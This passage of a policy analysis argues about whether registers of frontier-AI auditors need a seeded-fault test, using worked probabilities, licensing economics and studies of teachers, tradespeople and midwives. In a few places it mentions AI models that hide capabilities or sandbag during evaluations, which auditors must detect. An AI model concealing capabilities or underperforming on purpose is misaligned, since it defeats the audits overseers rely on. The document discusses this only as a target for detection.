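Suppose that 100 people apply, 40 of them are competent, and 80 per cent of the competent applicants and 50 per cent of the others hold the credential. The register then lists 32 competent auditors and 30 weak ones. A client who picks at random from the register has a 52 per cent chance of getting a competent auditor, compared with 40 per cent when picking from all the applicants. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured *p*, *s* or *f* for AI auditors.

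The credential helps so little because many weak applicants also hold it. Even if every competent applicant held it, the register would list only 40 competent auditors out of 70, or 57 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the weak applicants held it, the register would list 32 competent auditors out of 35, or 91 per cent. A certifier that wants an informative certificate should therefore focus more on screening out weak applicants than on attracting competent ones.

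### Adding a seeded-fault test

Suppose that in a seeded-fault test, a competent auditor finds each planted fault with probability 0.9, a weak auditor finds each with probability 0.5, and finding one fault does not affect the chance of finding another.

With ten faults and a pass mark of eight, a weak auditor is as likely to pass as a coin is to land heads at least eight times in ten tosses. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 56 contain eight or more heads, so 5.5 per cent of weak auditors pass. Competent auditors, who have a 0.9 probability of finding each fault, have a pass rate of 93 per cent. If the 62 people on the register take the test, about 30 competent auditors and two weak ones pass, so about 95 per cent of those who pass are competent.

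A test with three faults and a pass mark of two is much less useful. It passes 97 per cent of the competent auditors but also half of the weak ones, and only about 67 per cent of those who pass are competent.

| Who gets onto the list | Competent | Weak | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Credential holders | 32 | 30 | 52% |
| Credential holders who find two of three faults | 31 | 15 | 67% |
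| Credential holders who find eight of ten faults | 30 | 2 | 95% |
| Any applicant who finds eight of ten faults | 37 | 3 | 92% |

The numbers of auditors are rounded. In the last row, the regulator ignores the credential and lets everyone take the ten-fault test. The list is slightly less reliable but gains seven competent auditors, who might include people like the four specialists with no certificates. The regulator has to run 38 more tests, so requiring a credential first mainly saves money. In a field with so few skilled people, that saving may not justify excluding competent auditors.

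### Assumptions that could fail

The 95 per cent figure depends on the ten planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones and testing different things. If one technique can find all ten, an auditor will find all or none of them, depending on whether they know it. The test is then equivalent to one with a single fault, and the share of competent auditors among those who pass drops to about 66 per cent.

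Retakes also weaken the test. ISACA lets candidates who fail its AI audit exam try three more times within a year. If the seeded-fault test had the same rule, with new faults each time, about 20 per cent of weak auditors would eventually pass by luck, and the competent share would be 84 per cent. Leaked answers would do more damage. If a fifth of the weak auditors got them, the competent share would be about 80 per cent even without retakes.

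The result also depends on how many applicants are competent. If only ten of the 100 were, 15 per cent of the auditors on a register of credential holders would be competent. The ten-fault test would raise this to 75 per cent, so one in four of those who passed would still be weak. Frontier auditing may be closer to this case, because the work is new and a register could attract many firms that have never done it.

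Competent auditors may also find fewer faults than the example assumes. If they found each fault with probability 0.7, only 38 per cent would pass, and the test would exclude about 20 of the 32 competent auditors on the register. The team's poor results in the sandbagging game make this a serious possibility.

Finally, the model treats competence as all or nothing, although competence is a matter of degree. It also leaves out false alarms, which a real test would have to penalise.

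### When the test is worth its cost

In the main example, the ten-fault test removes about 28 weak auditors from the register and loses about two good ones. Let *L* be the expected loss from leaving one weak auditor on the register, *c* the cost of testing one person, and *V* the value of a good auditor whom the test wrongly excludes. The test is worthwhile if

28*L* > 62*c* + 2*V*

If each test costs $50,000 and losing a good auditor costs $500,000, the right-hand side is $4.1 million. The test then pays if a weak auditor causes an expected loss of more than about $146,000, which is less than half of what Brundage and colleagues expect the cheapest frontier audit to cost.

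For frontier models, *L* consists mostly of a small chance of a very large loss. If a weak auditor's mistake could lead to a loss of $1 billion, Illinois's threshold for a catastrophe, the test would be worth its cost even if each weak auditor had only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of making such a mistake. Nobody can estimate this probability accurately, but it would be hard to argue with confidence that it is lower.

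An examination is easier to justify when there are more candidates, because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose that preparing the models costs $2.5 million, however many people take the test, and that examining each person costs another $10,000. With 62 candidates, the total is about $50,000 each. With only six, and the same mix of competent and weak auditors, *L* would have to be about $1 million for the test to be worth its cost. States could avoid much of this expense by sharing one test instead of each building its own.

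*L* is also the loss compared with what the client would do otherwise. If removing a weak auditor leads the developer to hire a good one, the gain is large. If the developer goes without an audit, the only gain is that nobody relies on a worthless report.

The inequality can also help to set the pass mark. Raising the mark from eight faults to nine would increase the competent share from 95 to 99 per cent, but it would exclude about six more good auditors and only about one more weak one. Established auditors might favour the higher mark because it would leave them with fewer competitors.

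### What economic theory says about licensing

Economists have studied this problem since *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrated it with second-hand cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell, and the average quality of cars for sale falls. If clients cannot recognise a good audit, careful auditors may similarly be unable to charge enough to cover the extra work.

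Hayne Leland (1979) found that minimum standards make people better off overall in some markets, though they are not generally the best possible solution. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, one condition that favours such standards in his model is that quality is cheap to provide, and he accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, as the established auditors in the example might.

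*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats licensing as a minimum training requirement. In its model, training makes high-quality work more likely, but licensing tends to benefit customers who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who would prefer something cheaper. Licensing may increase the total benefit to buyers and sellers when customers cannot observe how much training sellers have had.

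Other economists are more sceptical. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that markets where buyers cannot judge quality generally suffer from the problem Akerlof described. But he concluded that a minimum standard may or may not help, so the problem alone does not justify licensing. In a later model, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), customers can be better off with charlatans in the market, because prices fall to reflect the risk of hiring one. Forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices.

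This last argument works only if the customer bears the risk. A homeowner who hires a cheap decorator saves money and accepts the chance of a bad job. A developer that hires a cheap AI auditor also saves money, but if the auditor misses a dangerous capability, many of the victims will be people who had no part in the bargain. Leland's preference for certification is therefore less persuasive here, because letting clients choose an uncertified auditor is reasonable only if they are the ones who will suffer from a poor choice.

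### Teachers, home repairs and midwives

Studies of actual occupations have found mixed results. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared teachers in New York City's public schools who had entered the profession by different routes. It used test results from more than 600,000 pupils aged roughly nine to fourteen, and adjusted for each pupil's earlier scores and background, the class, the school and the teacher's experience.

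Pupils of uncertified teachers did as well as pupils of certified ones, and no difference between groups was larger than about 0.03 standard deviations in maths. The gap between the best and worst quarters of elementary maths teachers was about ten times as large, at 0.33 standard deviations. Teachers' performance in their first two years predicted their later results better than their certification did.

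The study is good evidence that a credential can be almost useless for telling skilled people from unskilled ones, even in an occupation where skill varies a great deal. But it did not assign pupils to teachers at random, and test scores measure only part of what teachers do. It also doesn't compare teachers who had passed an examination with teachers who had not, since the Teaching Fellows, one of the groups that entered by another route, also had to pass the state's certification exams.

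*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. The website displayed a badge once it had verified a worker's licence, typically a few days after the worker uploaded the proof. Because of this delay, the researchers could compare the same worker's chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change, but a worker's first customer review produced a clear jump in those chances.

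Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser licensing rules. A one-standard-deviation increase in strictness, roughly the difference between requiring two exams and requiring two exams plus five years' experience, was associated with 2.2 per cent fewer quotes per job and 3.2 per cent higher prices. Under stricter rules, customers were no more likely to give five stars or to use the website again. The version published in 2024 reached the same conclusions.

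Farronato and colleagues say that customers may not notice a hidden danger until much later, and that the study's data might not reveal rare but very serious mistakes. Such mistakes matter most in a frontier audit, so the study's result is weak evidence against testing AI auditors. It is better evidence that clients will largely ignore a licence when they have a more direct measure of quality.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of licensing on a severe harm, death from pregnancy or childbirth. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states began to require licences for midwives, who had been unregulated. The study compared deaths before and after each law with the trend in states whose rules did not change. Licensing reduced these deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. Deaths from causes that midwives could not have affected, such as influenza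 and tetanus, did not fall in the same way, so general improvements in public health probably do not explain the result.

Licensing midwives seems to have saved many lives, but the examinations may have contributed little. Deaths fell by about 5 per cent in states that required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, by about the same amount in states that required an exam, and by about 13 per cent in states that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school. The differences between the three groups could be due to chance. One surviving exam paper had 12 questions, such as how to recognise kidney trouble in a pregnant woman, so it tested knowledge rather than skill at delivering a baby.

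Much of the instruction concerned hygiene and when to call a doctor. The modest requirement helped so much perhaps because a few common, easily avoided mistakes were killing people. AI testers can make mistakes of this kind too, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet, and a short compulsory course might prevent many of them. But basic instruction is unlikely to be enough for finding a capability that a model is hiding.

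Deaths also fell more in towns and cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly. They fell by about 9 per cent there and by less than 4 per cent in the countryside, where the estimated fall could be due to chance.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some states license and others do not, and estimated that licensing reduces the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation by about 12 per cent. The effects looked better in occupations that more states license, where the case for licensing may be strongest. *The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation*, a Federal Trade Commission report (Cox and Foster, 1990), similarly advised weighing costs and benefits case by case. None of this research compared a list of credentials with a realistic test of performance, so it is mainly a warning against assuming that any entry requirement will raise quality.

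### When an examination is the right check

The theory and the evidence suggest four conditions for adding an examination to a register.

A test is justified only if weak auditors can cause severe harm, particularly to people who did not choose them. Otherwise *L* is small, and the harm from higher prices and a shortage of auditors may outweigh the test's benefit.

A register needs an examination or another check only if clients also cannot judge the work themselves. The website's customers could read reviews written by people who had seen the finished job. A developer can review an auditor's punctuality and manners, but it usually does not know which faults the auditor missed.

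The existing credential must be poor at separating weak applicants from good ones. In the version of the example where only 5 per cent of weak applicants held the credential, the ten-fault test would remove about three weak auditors and lose two good ones. The regulator would have to test 35 people, which would be worthwhile only if *L* was very large.

There must also be a valid test, meaning one on which people who score higher also do better audits. A regulator without one may be tempted to use a written exam because it is available. If competent and weak auditors pass the exam at similar rates, it adds cost and delay without making the register more reliable.

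Frontier auditing seems to meet the first three conditions, but whether it meets the fourth depends on the task. Examiners could already set a fair test of whether auditors can find an exposed server or a safety report that contradicts the test logs. A test of whether they can find hidden capabilities would have to start as an experiment, because nobody has yet shown that performance in an auditing game predicts the quality of real audits.

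### Other checks

**Verified credentials and references.** A regulator should confirm credentials with the issuer before it pays for anything more elaborate. Suppose ten of the 30 weak auditors on the register had invented their certificates. Removing them would raise the competent share from 52 to 62 per cent, nearly as much as the three-fault test does, and would take 62 phone calls. References from earlier clients are useful if the client later found out whether the work was good. A company that was hacked through an obvious weakness a month after hiring a security tester can give a useful reference, but a developer that received a clean report on a model's biological capabilities may only be able to say that it was satisfied.

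**Supervised first audits** are a better choice than an examination when the work is too new or too varied for anyone to write a good test. The regulator could register new auditors provisionally and require an experienced auditor to supervise their first few audits. The New York study supports judging people on their early work, but it also shows how much luck affects any one result. In elementary maths, lasting differences between teachers accounted for only about 38 per cent of the variation in results between classrooms, after adjusting for the pupils.

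An AI auditor would have far fewer results to judge. If one model in ten had a serious fault, there would be a 73 per cent chance that a trainee's first three audits contained none. The supervisor could then assess how carefully the trainee worked but would learn little about whether she could recognise a serious fault. Planting a harmless fault in one of the three models, with the developer's agreement, would let the supervisor test this at modest cost.

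**Repeat audits of a sample.** An examination cannot detect an auditor who is capable but lazy, as the BF Borgers case showed in accounting. Repeating some finished audits can expose poor work by anyone involved, including subcontractors. If a regulator repeated one audit in ten at random, a firm that did three bad audits a year would have a 27 per cent chance of having at least one repeated. That may be enough to worry a firm with a reputation to lose, but if there are only a few dozen frontier audits, the regulator could repeat a larger share.

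Someone outside the profession should choose the audits and decide the penalties. According to Econlib, an online economics reference, licensing agencies are usually more eager to prosecute unlicensed practitioners than to discipline their own licensees, partly because professionals are reluctant to report each other. Repeat audits come too late to stop a weak auditor's first mistake, so they cannot replace a check on entry where one mistake could be catastrophic.

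If auditors are liable for the harm their mistakes cause, they have a reason to be competent whether or not the state can measure competence. Their insurers also have a reason to check their skill, and can charge weak firms more. Liability works well for losses that are fairly common, easy to trace to the audit and small enough for the firm or its insurer to pay, such as the cost of cleaning up after a minor security breach.

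Liability insurance is a poor check on auditors when their mistakes could contribute to a catastrophe. An audit firm with $5 million in assets and $20 million of insurance can pay at most $25 million, even if its mistake contributes to $1 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger loss. Insurers would also have hardly any past claims to help them judge which firms were risky. Compulsory insurance would still be useful for ordinary mistakes, but a regulator should not treat a policy as evidence that someone has tested the auditor.

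For some work, a plain register of names and addresses is enough. A New York bias audit comes fairly close to this, because software can do the arithmetic and another analyst can check it easily if the data are available. So does confirming that a developer has published its safety framework on time. An examination for work like this would mostly keep people out.

A plain register can also be a sensible first step where an examination will eventually be needed. It gives the regulator a list of people to invite to trial the test, and their results would provide the first real estimates of *p*, *s* and *f*. Until then, the register should not require a credential for entry, because the regulator would not know whether it was excluding weak auditors or good ones.
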